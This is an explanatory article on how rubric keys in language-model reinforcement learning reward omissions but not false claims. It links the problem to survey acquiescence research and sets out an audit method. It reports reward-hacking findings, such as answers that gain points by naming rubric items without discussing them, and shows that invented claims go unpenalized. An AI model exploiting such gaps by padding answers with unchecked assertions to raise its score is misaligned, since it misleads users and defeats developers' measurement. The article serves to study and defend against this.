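# Balanced keys in reward rubrics: penalizing false assertions as well as omissions

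## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what its key can leave out

In language model training, a rubric is a list of things to check in a model's answer, each worth a number of points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the idea to schools, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. AI developers now use rubrics for training as well as testing. A second language model marks each answer against the list, and the total score determines whether training makes similar answers more or less common.

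Much then depends on the rubric's key, which sets how many points each verdict on an item earns or loses. A key can reward dozens of true statements and contain nothing about false ones, so a model trained on it loses points for leaving things out but not for making things up. A balanced key puts substantial weight on both faults.

### From checklist to score

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, is simplest where a program can check the result, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. No program can check an explanation of why a spacecraft was lost, or advice on treating a patient. Good answers to such questions can be worded in many ways, and one answer can be partly right and partly wrong. Developers can instead train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects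 that such models tend to overfit surface features like length and formatting, and that they need a great many comparisons. A rubric replaces the vague question "how good is this?" with several narrow yes-or-no questions. An automatic check amounts to a rubric with a single item.

The rubrics in that paper, which give an idea of the usual scale, cover about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of seven or eight items per question. Language models wrote them from reference answers. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric includes 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why to correct the acidosis only partially at first, and 2 for an optional remark about the patient's base deficit.

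The language model that does the marking is the judge. In the set-up that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and the whole list in one call, and returns a true-or-false verdict with a short explanation for every item. If an item has several conditions, the answer must satisfy all of them, except where the item only offers examples. The verdicts then go into a weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues write as:

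$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge's verdict is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". With positive weights, the division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty items does not count for more than a prompt with five. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the same formula. Others subtract points for faults; *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, gives some items negative weights. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the list and give one overall rating from 1 to 10, without an explicit sum. This version did best in their tests, but it does not show how much each item counted.

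Only the verdicts on the listed items enter the sum, so a claim that no item covers does not change the reward.

### From score to training

The method that usually turns these rewards into changes in the model is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model in training, called the policy, writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each of these is a rollout. Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both sampled 16 rollouts per prompt; the *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64. The judge scores them all, and GRPO computes for each one an advantage:

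$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Other terms limit the size of each step and keep the policy close to a reference copy of itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Training can therefore make a mediocre answer more likely if the rest of its group is bad.

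An item therefore has no effect on training for a prompt where every rollout meets it or every rollout fails it. It changes all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels that change.

GRPO's training signal is also coarse. When the reward is one score for the whole answer, as a rubric score is, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer. If a rollout with nine correct sentences and one invented one scores above its group's average, training reinforces the invented sentence along with the other nine.

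### Three properties of an item

People often call a rubric item "negative", which can mean at least three things: the item checks that something is absent, a "yes" from the judge takes points away, or the item names a false statement. An item can have any combination of these properties, and a rubric writer who confuses them can end up rewarding the fault the item was meant to catch.

A rubric item is presence-based if an answer meets it by containing something, and absence-based if an answer meets it by being free of a fault. "Lists at least three symptoms" is presence-based, while "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions" is absence-based. Both examples come from Mahmoud and colleagues.

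Whether "yes" adds or removes points depends on the key and not on the wording. An item on which "yes" removes points is a penalty item. (Survey designers have a close relative in the reverse-keyed item, with which agreement lowers the score; they use it against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with anything.)

Many rubric items name a particular statement, which may be true or false. A penalty item that names one specific false claim is a false-statement item.

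Take an item meant to discourage false claims in an answer about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its author could write it in any of these three ways:

| Wording | Points for "yes" | Met when the fault is | Penalty item? | Statement named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The response avoids misinformation" | +2 | absent | no | none in particular |
| "The response contains misinformation" | −2 | present | yes | none in particular |
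| "The response states that a main engine exploded" | −2 | present | yes | a false one |

Gunjal and colleagues give "The response avoids misinformation" as an example of what they call a pitfall item. The item has a positive weight and rewards the absence of a fault, so a "yes" raises the score. A misinformed answer doesn't earn those points, but the item doesn't subtract any, even though it sounds like a penalty.

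A rubric can add two points for avoiding misinformation or subtract two for containing it, and the gap between a clean answer and a misinformed one is the same. Under GRPO, the advantages are also identical if the judge makes no mistakes and no floor cuts off low totals, because GRPO cancels any constant that all the rewards share and any common scale. In practice, the judge has to answer opposite questions under the two wordings, and someone has to match the sign of the weight to the wording.

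The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published word their pitfall items inconsistently, so neither a negative nor a positive weight scores all of them correctly. The medical question about bicarbonate has a pitfall item with weight −1, which an answer meets if it "does not mention" the risks of rapid overcorrection. A chemistry question has a pitfall item, also with weight −1, which an answer meets if it avoids treating a covalent acid as an ionic compound. Read literally, the medical item correctly takes a point from a bad answer, but the chemistry item takes a point from a good one. For training with the weighted sum, the team replaced these numbers with one weight per category, +0.9 for every pitfall, on the assumption that all pitfalls were worded positively. This corrects the chemistry item, but the medical item now rewards an answer for omitting the risks.

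The medical item is also unusual because it uses a negative weight to penalize an omission. A rubric can therefore contain negative weights without addressing false claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues sort rubric items by the behaviour that earns credit, which affects how their figures compare with those in other papers. When they analyse HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, they flip every penalty item so that an answer satisfies it by avoiding the fault. They therefore count an item about wrongly listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal as absence-based, although its wording describes something the answer contains.

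### Omissions and false assertions

An omission is something the answer should have said but did not. A false assertion is an untrue claim in the answer, whether the policy was mistaken or made it up. The difference matters a great deal to readers. If an account of a launch doesn't mention the weather, a reader who notices can look it up, but one who is wrongly told that the morning was warm has no reason to check.

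An omission and a false assertion get the same score on a yes-or-no item that checks for a true statement. If the item is "states that the morning was cold", an answer that never mentions the weather and an answer that calls the morning warm both get a "no" and receive zero.

Some scoring schemes separate omissions from errors. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), which tests models and does not train them, uses four verdicts on several of its dimensions. A fully met item earns all its points, a partly met item earns half, an omission earns nothing, and an error subtracts half the item's points. One model's answer to a question about follow-up care was graded on seven items of equal weight. It met one, partly met three and omitted three, and scored 35.71 out of 100. If the three omissions had been errors, it would have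 scored 14.29. A yes-or-no rubric with the same items would have given both answers the same score.

Even this scheme ties its errors to items on the list. A false claim about anything not on the list is a separate problem, and the following example contains two such claims.

### The Challenger question

The prompt is: "What caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986?" The key has five items, each worth 2 points, and all of them name true statements:

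- An O-ring seal in the right booster failed.
- The morning of the launch was unusually cold.
- Engineers had objected to launching.
- The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.
- The Rogers Commission investigated the accident.

Most of the facts here come from the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission. It traced the loss of Challenger to a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster's motor, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. The air temperature at launch was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than at the next coldest launch. Engineers at Thiokol, the contractor for the booster motors, had opposed the launch, and the commission found that they still opposed it after their management changed its position.

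The example also includes the false claims that a main engine exploded and that heat-shield damage caused the loss. A policy might plausibly produce either one. The main engines did show burn damage when salvage crews raised them from the sea floor, but the damage came from the loss of hydrogen fuel as the tank failed, and the Commission concluded that the engines had neither caused nor contributed to the accident. Heat-shield damage caused a different disaster, the loss of Columbia in 2003. For Challenger, the Commission found that no part of the shuttle system other than the booster joint had contributed to the failure.

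Now suppose that the policy produces four answers. Answer A gives three of the true statements and makes no false claim. Answer B gives all five and adds both false claims. Answer C says only "I don't know". Answer D gives two of the true statements and both false claims. A judge that makes no mistakes would mark them as follows:

| Answer | True statements | False claims | Points out of 10 | Reward |
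|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

Answer B gets full marks even though it blames the accident on an engine and a heat shield that had nothing to do with it. It would have scored the same without those two claims. Answer D, which is half false, scores 0.4 higher than an honest "I don't know".

If these four answers formed one GRPO group, the mean reward would be 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.36. The advantages would be +1.39 for B, +0.28 for A, −0.28 for D and −1.39 for C. A is the only answer that is both informative and free of false claims, but training would push the policy towards B five times as hard. Every token in B's sentence about the exploding engine would get the same +1.39 advantage as the tokens in its sentence about the O-ring.

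## What survey and test research found about one-sided keys

Survey researchers encountered one-sided keys long before anyone trained a language model. If "agree" raises the score on every item of a questionnaire, someone who agrees with everything gets the same score as someone who firmly holds the view in question. Psychologists call this indiscriminate agreement acquiescence, or yea-saying, and have argued for decades about how common it is and whether a balanced key fixes it. Only some of what they learned applies to reward rubrics.

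### Half the items the other way

The standard remedy dates back to 1932, when Rensis Likert advised that half of a scale's items should refer to the opposite pole of the attitude. Likert was the psychologist who gave his name to the "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" format. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025) recount his advice in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* and explain that a person at either end of the scale should agree with only half the items, so anyone who agrees with all of them stands out.

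In the 1940s the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach studied the same habit in true-false tests. He used the term "response set" for any tendency that makes people answer differently from how they would answer the same content in another form. One response set is a tendency to guess "true" when unsure. Such a guess earns a mark and looks like knowledge when the statement is true, but loses the mark when it is false. False statements therefore better separate students who know the answer from those who tend to guess "true". Cronbach also concluded that response sets matter most on hard or ambiguous items, and he preferred multiple-choice questions, which give the student nothing to agree with.

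The best-known test distorted by a one-sided key was the F-scale, a questionnaire that Theodor Adorno and colleagues developed in the 1940s to measure authoritarian attitudes. Agreement counted as authoritarian on every item. The psychologist Douglas Jackson later wrote a version in which each item meant the opposite, and gave both versions to the same people. Those who agreed with more of the original items should have agreed with fewer of the reversed ones, but they tended to agree with more. In *The American Voter* (1960), Angus Campbell and colleagues warned that less educated people might look more authoritarian on such scales simply because they agreed more readily.

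Leonard Rorer argued in a 1965 review, *The Great Response-Style Myth*, that psychologists had read too much into results like these. Many reversed items do not strictly contradict the originals. For example, someone can reject both the claim that obedience is the most important virtue in a child and the claim that it is unimportant without contradicting themselves. Rorer also pointed out that different measures of acquiescence correlated poorly with one another, which counts against the idea that yea-saying is a stable trait.

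His objection is strongest for attitude and personality items, where a person can sensibly accept both versions of an item or reject both. A factual true-false question has one right answer, so a tendency to answer "true" is easier to establish.

### What balance does to the score

Suppose a scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a respondent has no view either way. Her unbiased answers would average 3, but she tends to agree with items regardless of their content, which raises her average to 3.8. If agreeing with any item counts toward the same view, her score is 3.8, and she appears to hold that view fairly strongly.

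On a balanced scale, researchers recode the reverse-keyed items by subtracting each answer from 6, so a 5 becomes 1 and a 4 becomes 2. Her average of 3.8 on those items becomes 2.2. Averaging that with her 3.8 on the other items gives 3.0, which correctly places her at the midpoint of the scale.

More generally, let $T$ be a person's true position, $a$ the amount by which they agree too much, and $p$ the share of items on which agreement raises the score. Then

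$$\text{score} = p\,(T + a) + (1 - p)(T - a) = T + (2p - 1)\,a$$

The error equals $a$ on a one-sided scale and zero on a balanced one. If three-quarters of the items are keyed in the same direction, the error is $a/2$, or 0.4 in this example.

Balance also lets researchers estimate $a$. On a balanced scale, the opposite items cancel $T$, so a person's average answer before recoding is $3 + a$, whatever their true position. Konstabel, Lönnqvist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring single constructs by single items*, describe this raw average as a rough measure of acquiescence, which researchers can subtract from every answer or remove statistically. The Big Five Inventory-2, a widely used personality questionnaire, has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items partly for this purpose. Yoshino, Shimotsukasa and colleagues (2022), in *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of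 the Big Five Inventory-2*, subtracted each person's average across all 60 items from their answers before testing the questionnaire's structure.

The cancellation is exact only under assumptions that Konstabel and colleagues call improbable. People must over-agree by the same amount on both kinds of item, including reverse-keyed items that contain a "not". Each reverse-keyed item must also be the exact opposite of a forward-keyed one, so that someone whose honest answer to one is 4 would honestly answer 2 to the other.

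Balancing also assumes that the answer scale has room for the extra agreement. Someone whose true position is 4.6 cannot go above 5 on forward-keyed items, so her excess there is only 0.4. On reverse-keyed items, her honest answer of 1.4 rises by 0.8 to 2.2, which becomes 3.8 after recoding. Her balanced score is therefore 4.4, slightly too low. Likewise, someone at 1.4 scores 1.6, slightly too high.

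Stronger acquiescence makes this pull towards the middle severe. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, using a balanced ten-item scale with totals from 10 to 40. When yea-saying corrupts half of the answers, a person who should score 14 scores 24, and a person who should score 36 scores 26. With a balanced key, agreeing with every item no longer produces a high score, but neither person's views can be recovered from their total.

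### How common yea-saying is

*An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) shows Cronbach's effect on a large scale in polls from an online orientation programme for interns in India. The team derived the correct answers from the lecture transcripts, not from the students' votes. Among the 1,575 students who had answered at least ten true-false questions, 77% leaned toward "true", and the average student chose it 59.5% of the time, even though the correct answer was "false" on 54.6% of the items. On average, students got 76.9% of the true statements right but only 64.0% of the false ones.

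The false statements might have been harder, because some were lecture points with an error planted to catch students who had stopped listening. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared items with the same teaching purpose, and still found that the odds of a wrong answer were 1.79 times as high when the key was "false". The polls were ungraded and came from one programme, so the gap may differ in size in an examination. But a teacher who had asked only about true statements would have overestimated what the class knew.

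In opinion polls, the same tendency to agree can make false beliefs look more common than they are. In a correction to *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2025) stand by their finding that acquiescence inflates such estimates by up to 50%. They had randomly given each respondent either a statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its negation, written with "did not". Without acquiescence, the share who accept the original should equal the share who reject its negation.

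The original wording produced the higher estimate of belief on 52 of 53 questions asked in the United States and China. For a statement about the FBI director alerting Congress to new emails in October 2016, the original wording gave an estimate of 64% and the other wording gave 22%. If the pressure to agree is equally strong under both wordings, the best single estimate is the midpoint, 43%, and a poll that used only the original wording would have overstated belief by 21 percentage points.

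Much of the effect may come from careless respondents. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, found an average gap between the two wordings of 14.7 points in the original American data, 11.7 in a repeat on the same online platform, and only 4.9 in a repeat on a better panel of respondents. The original study had linked acquiescence to less education, but that result came from 14 miscoded respondents, and the corrected data linked it to more education. Cruz and colleagues attributed this link to inattentive and dishonest respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. The better panel showed no link between acquiescence and education.

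On personality questionnaires, correcting for acquiescence often makes little difference, roughly as Rorer would have expected. Konstabel and colleagues tried it on a 30-item inventory and found that the corrected scores predicted behaviour and matched acquaintances' descriptions no better, though the scales became somewhat more internally consistent.

These results are compatible with Cronbach's view that people tend to agree when they don't know the answer. People know much more about their own habits than about what an official told Congress four years earlier. The better panel in the study by Cruz and colleagues showed no significant wording gap on a widely reported rumour from the 2024 election. However, the same study found no correlation between acquiescence and scores on a short test of political knowledge, which is evidence against this explanation.

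### Invented terms as foils

Balanced keys compare answers to opposite statements. Another approach is to ask about things that do not exist. In 2003 Delroy Paulhus and colleagues published the over-claiming technique, in which people say how familiar they are with a list of names and terms. Most are real, but the researchers made up some of them, called foils. The best-known version has 150 entries, and one in five is a foil. Nobody can know a foil, so claiming to recognise one shows that a person is ready to claim knowledge they do not have.

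The scoring borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say "yes". It starts with two rates:

$$H = \frac{\text{real terms claimed}}{\text{all real terms}} \qquad F = \frac{\text{foils claimed}}{\text{all foils}}$$

If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, then $H - F$ is a simple index of knowledge and $(H + F)/2$ is a simple index of readiness to claim. Someone who claims everything ($H = F = 1$) or nothing ($H = F = 0$) gets a knowledge score of zero.

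Suppose one person claims 90 of the 120 real terms and 3 of the 30 foils, while another claims 108 real terms and 18 foils. A key with no foils ranks the second person higher, 108 to 90. When foils are included, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives the first person a knowledge score of 0.65 (0.75 − 0.10) and the second a score of 0.30 (0.90 − 0.60).

The classroom polls allow a similar calculation, with false statements in place of foils. Students accepted true statements at a rate of 0.769 and false ones at a rate of 0.360, a difference of about 0.41. A test made only of true statements would have measured only the first rate.

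Foils have their own weaknesses. If a made-up name resembles a real one, an honest respondent can claim it by mistake. A foil that nobody would find plausible detects no false claims. The technique also can't distinguish false claims made out of vanity from those caused by confusion or a careless tick.

### The case against reverse-keyed items

Many questionnaire designers now distrust reverse-keyed items. In their guide *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025) advise caution about mixing positively and negatively worded items. The most obvious danger is that respondents miss a "not" and give the opposite of the answer they intended. Even careful readers find some of these items hard. Nieto and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which difficulty and errors rose in a regular order. An introverted person finds "I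 am introverted" easiest to answer, followed by "I am extroverted", "I am not introverted" and finally "I am not extroverted". The last statement is true of the introvert, but agreeing with it takes the most mental steps.

Such mistakes weaken the link between an item and the rest of the scale, so the item is worse at distinguishing high scorers from low ones. They can also lead researchers to conclude that the scale measures two traits when it measures one. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together, often puts the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items into separate groups. According to Nieto and colleagues, simulations have produced this spurious second factor with only 10% of respondents answering carelessly.

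van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) went further in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, arguing that reversal does not even help with acquiescence. On a fatigue questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items, a yea-sayer who really is exhausted gets about the right score, while a yea-sayer who is full of energy gets a score that is much too high. If half the items are reversed, both land near the middle. The energetic person's score improves and the exhausted person's gets worse, so balancing has moved the error from one to the other.

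One study tested reverse wording with data from 700 Dutch patients with inflammatory bowel disease, who had filled in a 20-item fatigue questionnaire. Ten items described fatigue ("I feel tired") and ten described fitness ("I feel fit"). The researchers paired some items that had nearly the same content but opposite directions, and others that ran in the same direction but had slightly different content. They reasoned that if reversal reduced bias, the pairs matched on content should agree more closely.

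Answers correlated about equally for item pairs with the same content (an average of about 0.63) and item pairs with the same direction (about 0.65). Patients gave sharply conflicting answers, at least three points apart on the five-point scale, to 5.4% of the content-matched pairs and 5.0% of the direction-matched pairs. The ten fatigue items alone were almost as reliable as all twenty items (0.91 against 0.95 on a standard index that tends to rise with the number of items).

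The differences are small, and nobody knew how tired the patients really were, so the study is better evidence that the reverse-keyed items did not help than that they did much harm. Van Sonderen and colleagues nevertheless recommend wording every item in the same direction, and accept that researchers cannot use such a scale to identify people who agree with everything.

### Which reversals do least harm

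Elek and colleagues reply that this debate lumps together items that work in different ways. A designer can reverse "I am tall" by negating it ("I am not tall") or by using an opposite ("I am short"). Researchers usually treat the two as interchangeable, but people of average height don't:

| Respondent | "I am tall" | "I am not tall" | "I am short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | agree | disagree | disagree |
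| Average height | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Short | disagree | agree | agree |

A person of average height rejects both "I am tall" and "I am short". A statistical model that treats the two statements as opposites will classify these answers as inconsistent, although they are the only honest ones. Elek and colleagues suggest that answers like these, as well as careless ones, produce many of the spurious second factors. The conflicting answers in the fatigue study may have a similar explanation, since a patient can be neither fit nor tired.

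"Tall" and "short" are graded opposites, with a middle ground. "Alive" and "dead" are either-or opposites, so rejecting one normally means accepting the other. Adding "not" to a word doesn't guarantee an either-or contrast in ordinary speech. People often take "I am not big" to mean "I am small", though they don't take "I am not small" to mean "I am big".

The least harmful kind of reverse-keyed item is probably an affirmative statement that uses a familiar either-or opposite instead of "not". Readers don't have to process a negation, and they can't take a middle position that rejects both the statement and its opposite. This conclusion rests mostly on linguistic theory, and Elek and colleagues say that their proposals still need testing and that they cannot yet offer clear guidelines. Few pairs of words are clean opposites, and many traits that psychologists want to measure come in degrees.

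They also defend reverse-keyed items for a reason unrelated to acquiescence. Someone who disagrees with "I am very outgoing" may be shy or just about average, and a scale with no items about shyness cannot distinguish between the two.

### From respondents to policies

That last argument applies to rubrics almost unchanged. In the Challenger rubric, a "no" on "states that the morning was cold" can mean an omission or a false assertion. Adding the item "states that the morning was warm" separates the two, because an answer that never mentions the weather gets a "no" on both items, like the person who is neither tall nor short. Survey designers see this possibility as an unwelcome complication, but it is the reason for adding the item to a rubric.

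The comparison with acquiescence is looser. A survey respondent reads a statement and says whether it is true, but a policy normally never sees the items on its rubric. It reads a question and writes its own statements, so it has nothing to agree with. The nearest equivalent of yea-saying is asserting whatever seems relevant, with little regard for whether it is true. The judge does answer the items and may have response biases of its own, and the warnings about misread negations apply to the judge rather than the policy.

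This makes the over-claiming technique a closer model for a reward key than the balanced questionnaire. In the Challenger example, the five true statements can stand in for real terms and the two false claims for foils. If each answer's score is its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, Answer A gets 0.6, with three true statements and no false ones. Answer B, which included everything on both lists, gets zero, as does Answer C, "I don't know". Answer D, with two true statements and both false ones, gets −0.6. The one-sided key had ranked B first and D above C.

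Even so, foils are weaker in a rubric than in a questionnaire. Every survey respondent sees every foil, so someone who claims none of 30 has passed up 30 chances to bluff. Nobody asks the policy whether a main engine exploded, so an answer that doesn't mention the engine may come from a policy that knows better or from one that never thought of it. An answer that wrongly blames lightning also has a false-alarm rate of zero if the rubric's only foils are the engine and the heat shield.

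The rule that half the items should be keyed in each direction does not transfer to rubrics either. Questionnaires use half because over-agreement then cancels out. In a rubric, a false claim about the engine does not offset a true one about the O-ring, and the right weight for each depends on how much the error matters to the reader. A second factor is also less of a concern in a rubric. Fatigue and fitness are meant to be two ends of one trait, so it is a problem if they appear as separate factors in the data. Completeness and accuracy are different qualities, and a difference between an answer's scores on the two may be exactly what the developer needs to know.

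The largest difference is that a reward key changes the policy, while a survey key only measures the respondent. Someone who over-agrees by 0.8 before a survey still does so afterward, since their score gives them no reason to change. In GRPO, a habit that all rollouts share equally has no effect, but rollouts differ. Under a one-sided key, those that assert more have more chances to match an item and receive no penalty for false assertions. Training can then make those rollouts more likely, so the $a$ in the formula, which survey researchers treat as a fixed trait, can grow from one round to the next.

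Survey researchers who asked enough reverse-keyed questions can also estimate each person's acquiescence afterwards and subtract it from the scores. A developer who discovers after training that the key was one-sided can correct the scores in the same way, but the policy has already learned from the uncorrected scores.

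## Measuring how one-sided a key is and what it pays for an invented claim

A developer can find out how one-sided a key is before training starts, when the fix is only a matter of rewriting some items. The audit has three steps:

1. Sort the items by which edit to a good answer would lose the points: cutting a true statement, adding a false one, or changing something else, such as tone or length.
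2. Add up the weights in each class, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divide by the total.
3. Insert a false claim into a good answer, leave the rest alone, and score it again.

All five items in the Challenger key belong to the first class, so omissions carry 100% of the weight. An answer with all five true statements scores 1.0. Cutting the sentence about the cold morning lowers the score to 0.8, but adding a false sentence about an exploding main engine leaves it at 1.0.

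### Sorting the items

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, give a language model rules for telling presence-based items from absence-based ones. "Correctly states that X" counts as presence-based because "correctly" is attached to a specific fact. Limits such as "only X" or "without Y" count as absence-based, as does any item that both asks for content and forbids something, even if it mostly asks for content.

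These rules classify items by their wording, which is not quite enough for an audit of false claims. An answer can break an "only X" item by adding a true remark. A negatively weighted item such as "does not mention the risks" sounds like a prohibition, but an answer triggers it by leaving the risks out. The auditor can classify both items correctly by asking which edit to an answer would lose the points. Mixed items can go in a separate class, so that the auditor can report the result with and without them.

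### Where published rubrics put their weight

Mahmoud and colleagues did this kind of count on 12,956 items from the rubrics for 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. Another language model sorted the items by what the judge has to check. The team then repeated the count on HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians.

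| Category | What the judge checks | RubricHub, share of weight | HealthBench, share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific assertion | the answer makes a particular statement | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Entity enumeration | the answer lists certain things | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Topic mention | the answer discusses a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Safety disclaimer | the answer gives a warning or referral | 8.4% | 18.6% |
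| Style and communication | the answer has a certain tone or format | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Verified correctness | the answer contains no errors | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Constraint | the answer avoids something specific | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |
| Other | | 1.1% | 1.4% |

In RubricHub, presence-based items outweigh absence-based ones by more than ten to one. In HealthBench the ratio is a little over three to one, partly because it has penalty items. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong.

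Items aimed at false claims probably hold less weight than the absence-based total. Verified correctness concerns truth, but only some constraints do. One published example forbids inventing eligibility criteria, while other constraints may rule out material that is true but unwanted. If the sorting is right, items aimed at false claims hold between 3.6% and 8.6% of the weight in RubricHub, and between 7.8% and 22.5% in HealthBench.

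The sorting is not perfect. One HealthBench item in the entity enumeration category requires the answer to explain that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions, which looks more like a specific assertion. Mix-ups between two presence-based categories don't affect the totals, but mix-ups between presence-based and absence-based items would, and they would change the smaller absence-based class proportionally more. If one-twentieth of RubricHub's presence-based weight were actually absence-based, the absence-based share would rise from 8.6% to about 13%, and the key would still be heavily one-sided.

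Averages can also hide prompts whose rubrics have no item about false claims. Because GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, a balanced rubric for one prompt can't make up for a one-sided rubric for another. An audit should therefore report how many prompts have no item about false claims, as well as the overall share of such items.

### Minus signs and pitfall labels

The sorting is necessary because counting negative weights can miss absence-based items. In the RubricHub data that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, every weight was positive, and the absence-based items worked by giving points only to answers without the fault.

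In other rubrics, counting minus signs overstates the number of penalties for false claims. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how HealthBench scores answers. Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points. The scorer adds the points for every item the answer meets, divides by the sum of the positive points, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

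One of their examples is a question about a haemophilia patient whose joint is still bleeding after treatment. The rubric penalizes an omission by deducting 10 points, the largest possible deduction, if the answer fails to tell the user to call for emergency help. Another item gives 10 points for saying this in the first sentence or two, so an answer that leaves it out scores 20 points lower than one that opens with it. The other two items reward mentioning fluids and recommending a specific dose of clotting factor. None of the four penalizes a false statement. Read literally, the dose item would even give 8 points for a made-up dose, since it doesn't require the dose to be correct.

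An item's label is no more reliable than its sign for identifying whether the item penalizes a false assertion. In the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, 13.1% of the medical items and 14.5% of the science items are labeled "pitfall", but the instructions to the models that wrote the items defined pitfalls as common mistakes or omissions. For the medical rubrics, the instructions also required every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and only "Recommends" describes something that an answer asserts.

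In the medical example about bicarbonate, the only pitfall penalizes an omission, so the rubric has no item aimed at false claims. The chemistry example does better because its pitfall concerns a false assumption. The published totals do not count these two kinds of pitfall separately.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) has the same ambiguity, because its grading instructions define a pitfall as "a mistake or omission" to avoid. The judge gives the same verdict in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the verdicts on such items could not tell whether the policy's answer did something bad or left out something it needed.

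Counting items can also give a very different result from summing weights. In both examples from Gunjal and colleagues, one item in seven (14%) is a pitfall. In the rubrics as written, the pitfall has 1 point out of 23 in the medical example and 1 out of 25 in the chemistry example, or about 4%. Under the category weights the team used for training, it has 0.9 out of 5.3 in both, or 17%. The audit should use the weights in the training code, because only those affect the policy.

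### Inserting a false claim

A rubric's weight shares show what its author intended to penalize, but finding out what changes the reward requires editing an answer and scoring it again.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test of this kind, carried out before any training. The team took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in several ways, and scored each version with an ordinary weighted sum. One edit was a paraphrase that kept the meaning, which served as a control. The average changes, on a scale where full marks are 100, were:

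| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a high-risk test that the patient does not need | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |
| Name the topic of an item | −0.4 |
| Name a concrete thing from an item, without discussing it | +7.3 |

Adding the needless test did not detectably lower the reward, since a harmless paraphrase alone moved it by about a point. According to the paper, this is because "no criterion forbids it". Deleting the main advice also lowered the reward by almost nothing, while inserting the name of something on the list raised it by about seven points.

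Naming things raised the reward less outside medicine. It added 2.4 points in general dialogue and 1.3 in writing, and lowered the reward by 0.8 in science. In science, 195 of 300 answers kept exactly the same reward after the edit, compared with 37 of 300 in medicine. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 items and included negative weights, while those in the other three fields had about 27 to 32 items, all with positive weights. Either the subject or the rubric's structure could explain the difference, and the team could not separate the two with only four fields.

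Recommending a needless test is bad advice, not an invented fact, so an audit of false claims needs its own edits. A language model can draft them. Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to write worse versions of 3,027 clinician-approved health answers, to see whether judges would prefer the originals. The model had to list every passage it added or removed, and people screened the results. The edits could add errors and remove useful content in the same answer. An audit has to separate these changes, or a score lowered by a missing sentence may look like a penalty for a false one.

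For the same reason, the false claim should be added to the answer rather than substituted for a true one. Changing "the morning was cold" to "the morning was warm" in a perfect Challenger answer lowers the score to 0.8, but so does deleting the sentence.

A few other precautions make the result easier to interpret:

- Insert a true sentence of similar length into another copy of the answer. If that changes the score as well, the judge may be reacting to length.
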